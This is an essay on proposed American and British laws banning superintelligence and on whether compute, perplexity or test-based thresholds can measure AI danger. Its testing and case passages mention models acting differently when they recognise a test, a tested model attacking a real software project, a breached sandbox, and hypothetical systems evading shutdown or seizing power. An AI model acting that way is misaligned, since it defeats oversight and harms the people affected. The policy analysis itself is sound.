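Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research grew stronger in November. METR, whose staff had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration, and it saw no bottleneck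 that would prevent further acceleration. According to Anthropic's own figures, cited in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, AI systems completed 26% of the company's research and development work in August with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier.

A defendant could dispute whether a doubling means that AI "greatly" accelerates research, since METR measured progress on well-specified tasks and the speed-up belongs to a whole company with its staff and chips, not to one model. But Anthropic's safety policy makes that argument harder. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the estimate, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", set at a doubling of the earlier pace. She concluded that Anthropic had already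 crossed it. On 10 November the company said it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models. A jury would probably accept that "dramatically" accelerated research is also "greatly" accelerated. Schlangen observes that the Act also bans the capacity to "automate" research, without a qualifier such as "greatly".

Casar now favours a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and thinks it might win some Republican votes. The Act uses the term only once and never defines it. *Technical primer*, from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, says that people often use the term for the full automation of AI research, with no human intervention needed. A ban on full automation would leave today's models legal, because people still set the priorities and judge the results. A company could also evade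 it easily by keeping one employee to approve whatever the system proposed.

ControlAI's draft is meant to prevent this by testing whether a person specified or approved the objectives and methods before each material stage of the research, but it doesn't set a standard for how closely that person must look. For hacking and the other skills, the draft excludes human involvement that is "nominal or perfunctory", but its definition of automated research omits those words. An employee who approves each stage without scrutiny might therefore keep an automated laboratory within the law.

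The sponsors could reply that a ban is supposed to change what companies do. Casar, quoted by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, wants Congress to ban "AI systems too powerful to control". If today's systems fit that description, covering them is not a flaw in the ban. Under the early summary, the new department would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so a company might repair a model instead of destroying it.

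Repair would be difficult for hacking, because the same skill finds flaws for attackers and defenders. The sceptic is right that the Act doesn't separate the dangerous ability from the useful one, but a legislature can forbid both, as it does when it bans a pesticide that kills bees as well as beetles. Step 3 is therefore wrong that this is impossible, though it would mean losing the useful ability too. Whether that loss is worthwhile is a political question, and the sponsors weaken their case when they suggest that little would be lost. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of "medical breakthroughs", but the most capable models are also the most likely to have a listed trait.

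### Ordinary progress as evidence of a crime

A different objection to the presumption in ControlAI's draft is that it could cover almost any successful upgrade. A model that improves at programming usually improves at finding flaws in programs, and a model that understands people better can also manipulate them better. Either change could count as a material improvement in a listed skill. If a company were tried for making a better programming assistant, the court would have to presume from the start that the upgrade carried a substantial risk of leading to superintelligence, which is half the case against the company.

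The draft's defenders can point out that the prosecution must still prove that the developer disregarded the risk, and a developer who followed the section 13 precautions has good evidence that it did not. The minister must also keep the burden proportionate to the risk that an activity will improve a listed skill, which should spare a small company making a tool to sort invoices.

These safeguards would protect a careful company better than they would protect its employees. Under section 22, anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to another person's offence is guilty too. An individual has a defence only if they can show that they did not intend to take part in such activities, could not reasonably have known they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. A junior engineer who merely suspected they were contributing to an offence would fail the second condition.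 The engineer's safest course would be to resign, unless the new whistleblowing rules gave them immunity.

The American Act has a related weakness, because its definition of a precursor depends on the words "could lead to". Under the US Constitution, a criminal law must give people fair notice of what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that applied to crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury", partly because judges had no reliable way to estimate that risk. Estimating whether a trait could lead to superintelligence is surely harder. The list of six should protect most of the ban from such a challenge, since a court can decide whether a system hacks computers without judging whether hacking could lead to superintelligence.

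### Permanence and foreign rivals

Some people who want strong rules still think these bans go too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the American sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". He had earlier called for an enforceable agreement between the United States and China. (Seven weeks after his comment on the bill, the Alliance joined the Californian lawsuit that seeks to freeze AI development, so his idea of a measured approach may have changed.)

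One complaint is that the American ban is permanent. The Statement on Superintelligence allows the prohibition to end once scientists and the public are satisfied, but the Act has no such condition. The difference is small because any later Congress could repeal the Act, but it would matter if scientists learned to control such systems and a minority in the Senate blocked repeal.

The complaint about foreign rivals is more serious. Casar acknowledges that some people, including in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. President Trump expressed the underlying fear in September, when he told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was leading China "by a lot". If a Chinese company built a system that escaped control, American companies' compliance with a domestic ban would not protect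 Americans from it.

Trump's boast also supports the temporary pause, because a country that is far ahead can stop for a while without losing its lead, and the larger the lead, the longer it can stop. It doesn't support the permanent ban, which would outlast any lead. Both American sponsors accept that a domestic law is not enough. Their bill would require the new department to work with the State Department on international agreements to ban superintelligence, and Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate limits with China's president, Xi Jinping. Casar objected to relying on the industry's voluntary commitments, saying that this "is not how this works in any other industry".

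The same objection applies with more force to Britain. Under section 38, an offence requires that a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom. That could include Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, but most of the leading developers do most of their work elsewhere. ControlAI doesn't claim that a British ban would stop them. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic prohibition as a first step towards an international agreement. The draft would oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban and to convene or co-convene a ministerial meeting at least twice a year. Sobel wants to use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies for the same purpose. Britain would be more persuasive in asking other countries for a ban if it had already adopted one, though it would be giving up less than the United States or China.

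### The case for a broad ban

Supporters of the bills know that they are broad. In a statement that Stan quotes, Sanders compared the industry to a driver heading for a cliff, who must do more than slow down: "You hit the brakes." Some people who work at AI companies agree with him. Cappelletti reports that Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill because he thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, considers an existential catastrophe the most likely result of the current path.

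The drafters argue for a broad ban because making it too narrow would be the worse mistake. An overly broad ban would deprive people of useful products until the legislature corrected it, whereas the legislature might no longer exist to correct one that was too narrow. The drafters also cannot wait to see which traits matter, because a trait may prove decisive only when it is too late to add it to the list.

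This argument can justify a ban even if the legislature thinks disaster is unlikely. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a model with a forbidden trait would be worth $50 billion to its users, and that the disaster would cost $10 trillion. The ban is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.5 percentage points, since 0.5% of $10 trillion is $50 billion. On these figures, the legislature would break even if it forbade 199 harmless models and one that would have caused the disaster. If the disaster is human extinction, valued at $1,000 trillion, a reduction of more than 0.005 points is enough.

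The calculation, however, uses the amount by which the ban reduces the risk, not the full risk from the model. If the model has a 1% chance of causing the disaster, but a foreign company would have an 80% chance of causing it anyway, the ban lowers the risk by only 0.2 points. The ban then costs more than it saves in the $10 trillion example, though not in the case of extinction. The supporters' case for a broad ban therefore depends partly on getting the treaty they hope for.

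It also leaves out how a law is enforced when everyone is breaking it. If every leading developer has a model with a forbidden trait, prosecutors cannot charge them all. They might choose the most dangerous company, or the one that has annoyed the government. A developer that wanted to behave well would have to depend on prosecutors' restraint, because no evidence of safety would make its model legal.

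## Whether a measured threshold can stand in for the danger

Prosecutors would need less discretion if the law set a numerical threshold. One clause of the American bill does this by pausing systems trained with 10^25 or more arithmetic operations. Anyone with the developer's records can check the number of operations without deciding whether a model is deceptive. That number is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of a danger that cannot be measured directly. Step 3 of the sceptic's argument would fail if legislators had a proxy that always crossed a known threshold before people lost control and stayed below it for harmless models. The main candidates are the computation used in training, the model's skill at predicting text, and its results in tests of dangerous abilities.

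### Training compute

A compute threshold applies a legal rule to models trained with more than a set number of operations. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models above 10^25 operations, and California's SB 53 applies to models above 10^26. A developer can work out the number of operations before training begins, so a rule can apply before a dangerous system exists. Training runs of this size need thousands of specialised chips, which are hard to hide. The number also doesn't depend on how the model behaves when it is inspected.

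But the figure measures computation, and the research group Epoch AI explains that developers need less of it to reach a given capability as software improves. Suppose the amount needed falls by two-thirds each year. A model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 4 × 10^24 in three years, which is below both thresholds, but it would be just as dangerous.

A fixed threshold on training computation covers a growing number of ordinary models over time. According to Our World in Data, the computation used to train notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, it grows tenfold in about nineteen months.

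On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10^26 training operations, including some that advanced the state of the art, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic had called the 10^26 threshold a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently. He also wants regulators to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

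The disclosure is a problem for treaties that would rely on monitoring large data centres. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the figure includes training after the first stage, and worries that unmonitored computers may soon be enough to train a dangerous model. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replies that the word "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to have used more. Outsiders can't easily settle such questions because, according to Our World in Data, about half of the notable models have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading ones. A regulator would therefore need access to developers' records.

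Developers have also changed the stage at which they spend computation. They used to improve models mainly by enlarging pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes a shift towards reinforcement learning, which produced OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that progress beyond pretraining could make regulation more diffuse and complex, and recommended greater transparency and a search for other technical bottlenecks. SB 53 counts a developer's reinforcement learning towards its total, but a training threshold leaves out the computation that customers spend running the finished model. The same model may solve a problem it would otherwise fail if it runs as an agent for a week instead of a minute.

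### Perplexity as a speed limit

Perplexity measures what pretraining achieves, however much computation went into it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Testers give it text it has not seen, note the probability it assigned to each piece that came next, and average the results on a logarithmic scale. If the model typically gives the right piece a one-in-four chance, its perplexity is 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. Developers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call pretraining loss. Better models have lower scores, so a limit based on perplexity would forbid scores below a certain figure.

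On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use perplexity to compare their models and set shared safety standards. They would agree not to pass certain limits until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. He also published OpenAI's scores, which included losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics (overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026). Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at about 0.7.

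Sam Altman and Greg Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A legislature would have to decide these things before making the proposal law.

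Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed OpenAI's figures and published Anthropic's in return, but argued that a limit based on loss alone would have three drawbacks.

First, loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Kaplan showed this with OpenAI's models, and *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the numbers. The capability score comes from Anthropic's internal version of an index that combines many tests.

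| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the most capable of the four. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although GPT-5.2 could do far more.

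Another Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), describes Kaplan's other two objections. A developer could make its loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining would also push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

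A limit could still slow AI progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 freely downloadable reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose by about 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best such models overall. If the result applies to the leading companies, a limit would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts it will apply exactly, especially once companies have a reason to put all their effort into later training. Even on his central estimate, an ability that would otherwise arrive in one year would arrive in about two, so the limit would allow more time to improve safeguards but not prevent the danger.

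Some of the time gained by the limit might be lost later. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) expect companies to keep discovering better training methods that the limit stops them from using. If regulators relaxed the limit, or a company broke it, those methods could produce a sudden jump in ability. Larsen and his co-authors still support the proposal, preferably with limits on research into such methods as well.

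Kaplan wants developers to track three things alongside loss: overall ability after all training, ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is accelerating AI research. According to Faisal, Kaplan would place outside auditors inside the companies to check the figures. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has suggested a rule based partly on time. After training an internal model that advances the state of the art, developers would wait a set number of days before using it for AI research.

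### Goodhart's law and the letter Z

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Larsen and his co-authors give an example that would defeat a limit on perplexity. Suppose a developer alters a model so that it gives the letter Z a probability of zero and never outputs it. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text would make the model's perplexity infinite. The model would therefore never fall below the legal limit, but it could still plan, persuade and hack using words without a Z.

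Any inspector would notice this trick. Larsen and his co-authors worry more about changes that have an innocent explanation. A company might start training its model to predict several words at once, or divide text into unusual pieces, and either change could make the score worse. Auditors could read the training code and briefly retrain the model to bring out hidden skill, but they may still be unable to tell whether the company was cheating or just doing research.

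Hernández predicted this kind of behaviour in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*. She expected policymakers to choose the easiest thing to measure, probably compute, and companies to work around it. She compared them to multinationals that avoid tax without breaking the law and achieve perhaps 80% of what the law was meant to prevent. A reader in Tokyo commented that Japan's tax authority is much tougher on such schemes, because it keeps some limits deliberately vague and can penalise a company that obeys the text of a rule in bad faith.

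An AI regulator could have a similar power to treat the model without a Z as though it had an honest score. This power would be easier to justify for an order to stop training than for a prison sentence, which requires fair notice.

### Tests that find mostly safe models

Testing a model for dangerous abilities seems a better approach, because the tester looks for what people fear. A general exam is not enough. Another commenter on Hernández's essay described a proposed ban on any model expected to score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. GPT-4 passed that mark in 2023 without anyone losing control of it. Tests for particular abilities, such as those on the two bills' precursor lists, would be more relevant, but even good tests sometimes give wrong results.

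Suppose that a regulator tests 100 models, of which 2 are dangerous. The test correctly identifies 90% of the dangerous models but also flags 10% of the safe ones. The regulator can expect these results on average:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Safe models | 9.8 | 88.2 | 98 |
| All models | 11.6 | 88.4 | 100 |

The test flags about 12 models, and only about 16% of them are dangerous (1.8 out of 11.6). Safe models are so much more common that the small share flagged by mistake outnumbers the dangerous ones caught. If the law bans every flagged model, it bans more than five safe models for each dangerous one. The test also has a 19% chance of missing at least one of the two dangerous models.

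A second test would help if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. If it were equally accurate, it would leave about 1.6 dangerous models and 1 safe one. But two tests that use similar tasks tend to make the same mistakes.

The regulator in the example also knows the test's accuracy, which no real regulator does. Doctors can try out a test for a disease on patients known to have it, but nobody has a collection of models known to be capable of escaping human control. The tests also go out of date. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

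Trivial changes to a request can alter a test result. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite experiments in which leading models switched between refusing and complying in 5 to 20% of cases when the form of a harmful request changed slightly but its meaning stayed the same.

Models may also change their behaviour because they recognise the test. In October 2026 the AI Security Institute published a study of a July incident in which a model it was testing attacked a real software project. The institute replayed the scenario with newer models from the same developer. They attacked less often, but their output also described the scenario as a test more often. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect how the models behave when they recognise a test. This makes a good result weaker evidence of safety, though it does not prove that the models would attack in real use, since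 a model can recognise a test and still be safe. Tests will need to be better hidden as models get better at spotting them.

### Three million clean trials

If an agent completes *n* trials without breaking into another computer, an inspector can conclude with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. An agent that breaks in with probability *p* in each trial has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of completing *n* clean trials in a row, which is close to e^(−*pn*) when *p* is small. The inspector can rule out a failure rate of *p* once that chance falls to 5%, which happens when *pn* reaches the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure.

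If each trial takes a minute, a thousand copies of the agent can finish the trials in about fifty hours. But the formula assumes that each trial is independent of the others, which is true of neither testing nor real use.

An inspector is unlikely to write three million different tasks. They might write 300 and run each 10,000 times. If the agent breaks in only when a task has a particular feature, such as a missing file on somebody else's server, repeating the other tasks reveals nothing new. The inspector effectively has 300 trials, so the bound on the failure rate is 1% rather than one in a million.

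In real use, copies of one model share the same weaknesses, so a change in popular software could cause thousands of them to fail at the same time. Agents may also pass on what they learn, as OpenAI's did in July through their shared message board. People who want an agent to misbehave look for a request that works and publish it, rather than choosing requests at random. An upgrade can also make the old trials irrelevant.

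### A certificate for a failure rate

Levy and Perl, researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, think regulators should nevertheless demand statistical evidence. They object that AI laws require developers to control risk without saying how much risk is acceptable. Aviation rules are more precise, requiring a critical function such as flight control to have a failure probability of no more than one in a billion per hour.

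The proposal has two stages. In the first, an authority publishes the highest failure rate it will accept and the range of conditions in which the system must meet it. A car's automatic brakes, for example, might have to recognise pedestrians despite glare, scratches on the lens and noise from an ageing sensor. In the second, a tester takes a sample of images, makes many slightly altered versions of each, and records how confident the system is in its most plausible wrong answer. If these confidence scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, the tester can estimate the chance of a mistake too rare to appear in the sample, much as hydrologists estimate the chance of a record flood from ordinary river levels. The tester then averages the results across images, adds a margin for sampling error, and issues a certificate if the total is below the limit.

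The tester does not need to see inside the model, and anyone can repeat the test to challenge the certificate. The authority would also have to decide openly how many failures the public should tolerate, which current AI laws let it avoid.

For rare disasters, however, the margin of error must be tiny, which takes a very large number of samples. Levy and Perl calculate the margin with Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true one. If individual scores can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a margin of one in a billion with 99% confidence requires about 2.3 billion billion samples.

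Assuming a normal distribution can replace that much data only if the distribution fits extremely well. When researchers added random typing errors to the input of large language models, the scores often failed the test for normality, which removes the formal guarantee. In one check, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the true value. That is impressive for a method of this kind, but an error of that size is 1.7 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion.

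Levy and Perl's certificate also applies only to the conditions that the authority has specified. It does not cover deliberate attacks or unfamiliar situations, where loss of control may be most likely to start. It suits a braking system that must recognise a pedestrian better than an agent that takes hundreds of steps to complete a spreadsheet, because no one can list all the wrong answers the agent could give. A certificate might be useful for one narrow function of a larger system, such as a filter that blocks forbidden images, but not for showing that people can always shut the system down.

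### When a crude proxy is good enough

One reply to these objections is that the law has always relied on crude proxies. A good driver on an empty road may be safe above the speed limit, and a drunk driver is dangerous even below it. Levy and Perl point out that a speed limit reflects the number of accidents society will accept in return for getting around, and doesn't guarantee anyone's safety. By this standard, it is unfair to reject a compute threshold just because it misclassifies some models.

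However, speed limits have advantages that AI thresholds lack. Speed makes crashes worse because a car going twice as fast has four times the energy. Drivers can't change that relationship, whereas developers change the relationship between compute and ability every year. Crashes are also common enough for officials to learn from them and adjust the limit, but officials might be unable to do the same after a true loss of control over AI.

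A crude proxy is good enough if mistakes in either direction are tolerable and officials can move the threshold faster than developers can get round it. Whether mistakes are tolerable depends on how the law treats models on each side. If crossing the threshold only brings an inspection, a harmless model is delayed by a few weeks and the regulator may learn something. If crossing it brings a permanent ban or a prison sentence, the proxy has to be much more accurate. And if staying below it exempts developers from all scrutiny, they can use the threshold to work out how to avoid the law.

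In Case C, where a routine upgrade can evade shutdown but has never done so, a compute threshold could trigger an inspection before anyone suspected it had this ability, though the inspectors might still miss it. A perplexity limit would probably not apply if the upgrade came from reinforcement learning. A compute threshold would be less useful in Case B, because an agent need not be especially large to break into another firm's computers while finishing an ordinary task. Trials on a mock network would provide better evidence, and society can withstand the failures they miss.

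The developer in Case A, who is building a system to seize power, has a strong reason to falsify its scores, so a regulator would do better to monitor its chips. In Case D, all the systems that fail together could be below every threshold, because each proxy applies to one model at a time.

Step 3 is right that no known measurement reliably separates a model that will escape control from one that won't, but law can still act before harm occurs. A legislature can use a measured threshold to decide which developers must answer questions, or to impose a temporary halt if it is willing to stop many harmless models too. It should not treat a score on the permitted side of the threshold as proof that a model is safe.

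## Earlier bans on the causes of accidental harm

Governments have often banned things that cause unintended harm. People who sold refrigerators in the 1970s didn't mean to damage the ozone layer, and virologists who study dangerous viruses don't want to start a pandemic. Some of these bans worked very well and others hardly at all, mostly for reasons that had little to do with anyone's intentions.

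### Ozone: a list of chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable and not poisonous, so manufacturers put them in refrigerators, fire extinguishers, foams and many other products, according to NOAA, the American oceans and atmosphere agency. But their stability also lets them drift intact into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that shields people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

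The Montreal Protocol, which governments adopted in September 1987, limits the production and consumption of listed chemicals rather than forbidding ozone depletion itself. The list originally had five CFCs and three related gases. It now has nearly 100 substances, according to Global Issues' *Ozone layer recovery is on track, due to success of Montreal Protocol* (2023). Every country has ratified the treaty. Each government reports its production, imports and exports every year and makes its companies comply. Richer countries pay into a fund that helps poorer ones switch to alternatives.

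Countries have phased out nearly 99% of banned ozone-depleting substances, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Ozone layer recovery is on track, helping avoid global warming by 0.5°C*. If current policies continue, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. Those dates come from a 2022 assessment, and the full version of the next one is due at the end of 2026. In November, NOAA (2026) reported that unusual weather had made this year's Antarctic hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but that the ozone layer was still on track to recover later this century. The hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if the air still held as much of these chemicals as it did in 2000.

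Recovery is slow because the gases last for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that their levels over Antarctica have fallen since 2000 by only about a third of the amount needed to return to levels from before the hole appeared. The treaty succeeded partly because the damage, though serious, left people decades to stop it.

Scientists can measure CFCs in the air, so inspectors did not have to rely on governments' reports. In 2018, scientists noticed emissions that the reported production could not explain. Investigators traced much of the increase to China, which then remedied the problem, according to The Week's *The ozone will be completely healed by 2066, UN says*.

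The treaty's exemption for feedstock, chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products, has caused more lasting trouble. Negotiators exempted it because they expected very little to escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate losses at about 3.6% of production, rather than the 0.5% in their reference case, and feedstock use is rising. If nothing changes, these emissions could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by seven years, with a range of six to eleven. In November 2025, the treaty's members discussed controlled substances used as feedstocks but postponed a decision (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, 2025).

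The treaty is a useful model for Case D, in which several firms' systems cause a failure that none would cause alone. Governments limited the chemicals that deplete ozone without having to work out whose emissions had caused the damage. For interacting AI systems, however, no one has yet identified a shared component that governments could limit.

### Pathogen research: a definition that keeps moving

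In gain-of-function research, virologists alter viruses to learn which mutations would make them more dangerous, so that health officials know what to look for. The fear is that an altered virus could escape. In October 2014, after a series of accidents at American government laboratories, the United States paused new federal funding for experiments that might reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause stopped about twenty projects. Within months officials had exempted several of them, including work to infect mice with MERS, which researchers needed to test treatments. In December 2017 the government lifted the pause and replaced it with a special review of the riskiest proposals.

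That review depended on a definition, which soon caused a dispute. In experiments in Wuhan funded partly by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), mice infected with a modified bat coronavirus became sicker than mice infected with the original. Critics called this gain-of-function research. NIH replied that the work had not needed special review because nobody had shown that the bat viruses could infect people. It also said that these viruses were too distantly related to the one behind COVID-19 to have caused the pandemic.

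A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an order to end federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and to revise or replace that policy within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The White House said in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Achieves Improved Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), that researchers had used "subjective interpretation" to evade oversight. The administration missed the deadline, and Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay. The replacement came out in late July 2026, almost eleven months late.

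*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal money for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if the research could also have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible and changing which species it infects. The ban can apply even if the researchers don't intend any of these outcomes. Research that could lead to one of them may go ahead only if an independent body has reviewed it and agreed that the ban doesn't cover it.

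The old rules relied on a limited list of pathogens. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) describes the change as a move to judging the potential consequences of the research. A list misses organisms that nobody has thought of, but experts are more likely to disagree about whether a risk is "substantial" than about whether a virus is on a list. The new rules therefore require more subjective interpretation, which the government had set out to reduce.

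Scientists must certify in writing whether their proposals fall under the policy, and each year the review body may audit up to a quarter of those certified as falling outside it. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal life-science funding for up to five years. The same penalty may apply to a team that fails to recognise and report dangerous results it did not anticipate. A team that suspects it has produced such results must stop work at once and report them within 24 hours.

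That duty would suit Case C, in which a routine upgrade gives a model the unplanned ability to evade shutdown. The developer would break the rule by missing the ability or carrying on after finding it, but not by creating it. But a model may show nothing unusual in its tests, whereas a virologist can see that the mice are sicker.

The policy's main gap is privately funded research. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow it, and the government acknowledges that a complete ban would need legislation. A condition on research grants would have even less effect on AI, because the leading developers mostly spend private money.

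Nobody can count the pandemics these rules have prevented. The 2014 pause affected only about twenty projects, and the 2026 policy is too new to judge. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue detailed guidance. The 2025 suspension of federal funding remains in force until they do so and the review system is in place.

### Nuclear arms control: when the weapon is wanted

Nuclear weapons are a less exact precedent, because governments built them on purpose, but nobody wanted the fallout from testing them. In 1954 an American bomb at Bikini Atoll exploded with about two and a half times the predicted force, and radioactive ash fell on nearby islanders and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water.

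The countries that signed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty gave up little, since they could still test underground. They could also check on each other, because an explosion in the open air scatters debris that other countries can detect from far away. The amount of radioactive carbon in the air, which the tests had roughly doubled, soon began to fall. France and China did not sign, and continued atmospheric tests until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

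A similar rule for AI would let developers test an agent's hacking skills only on networks with no route to the internet. It would forbid only the conditions in which a test can harm outsiders, not the skill or the test itself. It would prevent some incidents like Case B, where an agent breaks into another firm's computers, but only those that happen before release. Containment can also fail, as it sometimes did in underground nuclear tests and as it did with OpenAI's sandbox.

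A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, because the United States, China and several other countries whose ratification it requires have not ratified it. Even so, only India, Pakistan and North Korea tested nuclear weapons in the two decades after the treaty, about ten times in total, compared with about 2,000 tests worldwide in the half-century before it. A worldwide network of sensors monitors for explosions, so a country that tests a bomb can expect others to know.

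Hernández's *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* models its proposal on the rules for bomb material, citing thresholds of 8 kg of plutonium and 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. The International Atomic Energy Agency does use these figures, but not as the limits of a ban. It calls them "significant quantities", roughly the amounts from which someone might be able to make a bomb, after allowing for manufacturing losses. Its inspectors use them to decide how much missing material should cause alarm and how quickly they must be able to detect the loss. Japan legally owns more than 40 tonnes of plutonium, over 5,000 times the significant quantity, because it has declared the material and lets inspectors check that none has gone missing.

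Her third example, missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km, comes from guidelines for exporters, not a ban on owning missiles. These corrections don't defeat her argument that law needs measurable precursors, but they suggest a different use for those precursors. An AI regulator could let developers hold large numbers of chips if they declare the chips and can account for what each one is doing.

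The plutonium figure is also approximate. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kg, less than the official quantity. Inspectors can accept an imperfect plutonium threshold because the physics behind it is fixed, unlike the basis for a compute threshold.

Arms control limited the spread of nuclear weapons but did not stop it, and nine countries now have them. Cuéllar, Hinderstein and Relman (2025), in *Prevention Beats Nonproliferation*, point out that diplomats were too late in January 1946, when six countries resolved that the United Nations should take up the problem. By then the United States had used the bomb, and many governments were unwilling to give up the chance of having one.

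How far this applies to AI depends on what governments think they would give up under a ban. No government wants to lose control of an AI system, which should make agreement easier than it was over nuclear weapons. But governments do want the abilities that might lead to that loss of control, as Trump's boast about winning superintelligence made clear. The developer in Case A, who wants a system that can seize power, is like a country that wants a nuclear weapon. To stop such a developer, a ban would have to rely on inspections rather than a shared fear of accidents.

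### Mirror bacteria: restraint before the thing exists

Many of the molecules of life come in one of two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. In every known organism, DNA is right-handed and proteins are left-handed. A mirror bacterium would be built entirely from the reversed molecules, some of which chemists can make. Immune systems might fail to recognise it, and the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might be unable to eat it. It could then spread through people, animals, crops and ecosystems. Ruslan Medzhitov, an immunologist at Yale, told the immunologists' association AAI (2025) that it could be devastating if mirror bacteria "were created and unintentionally got out of control".

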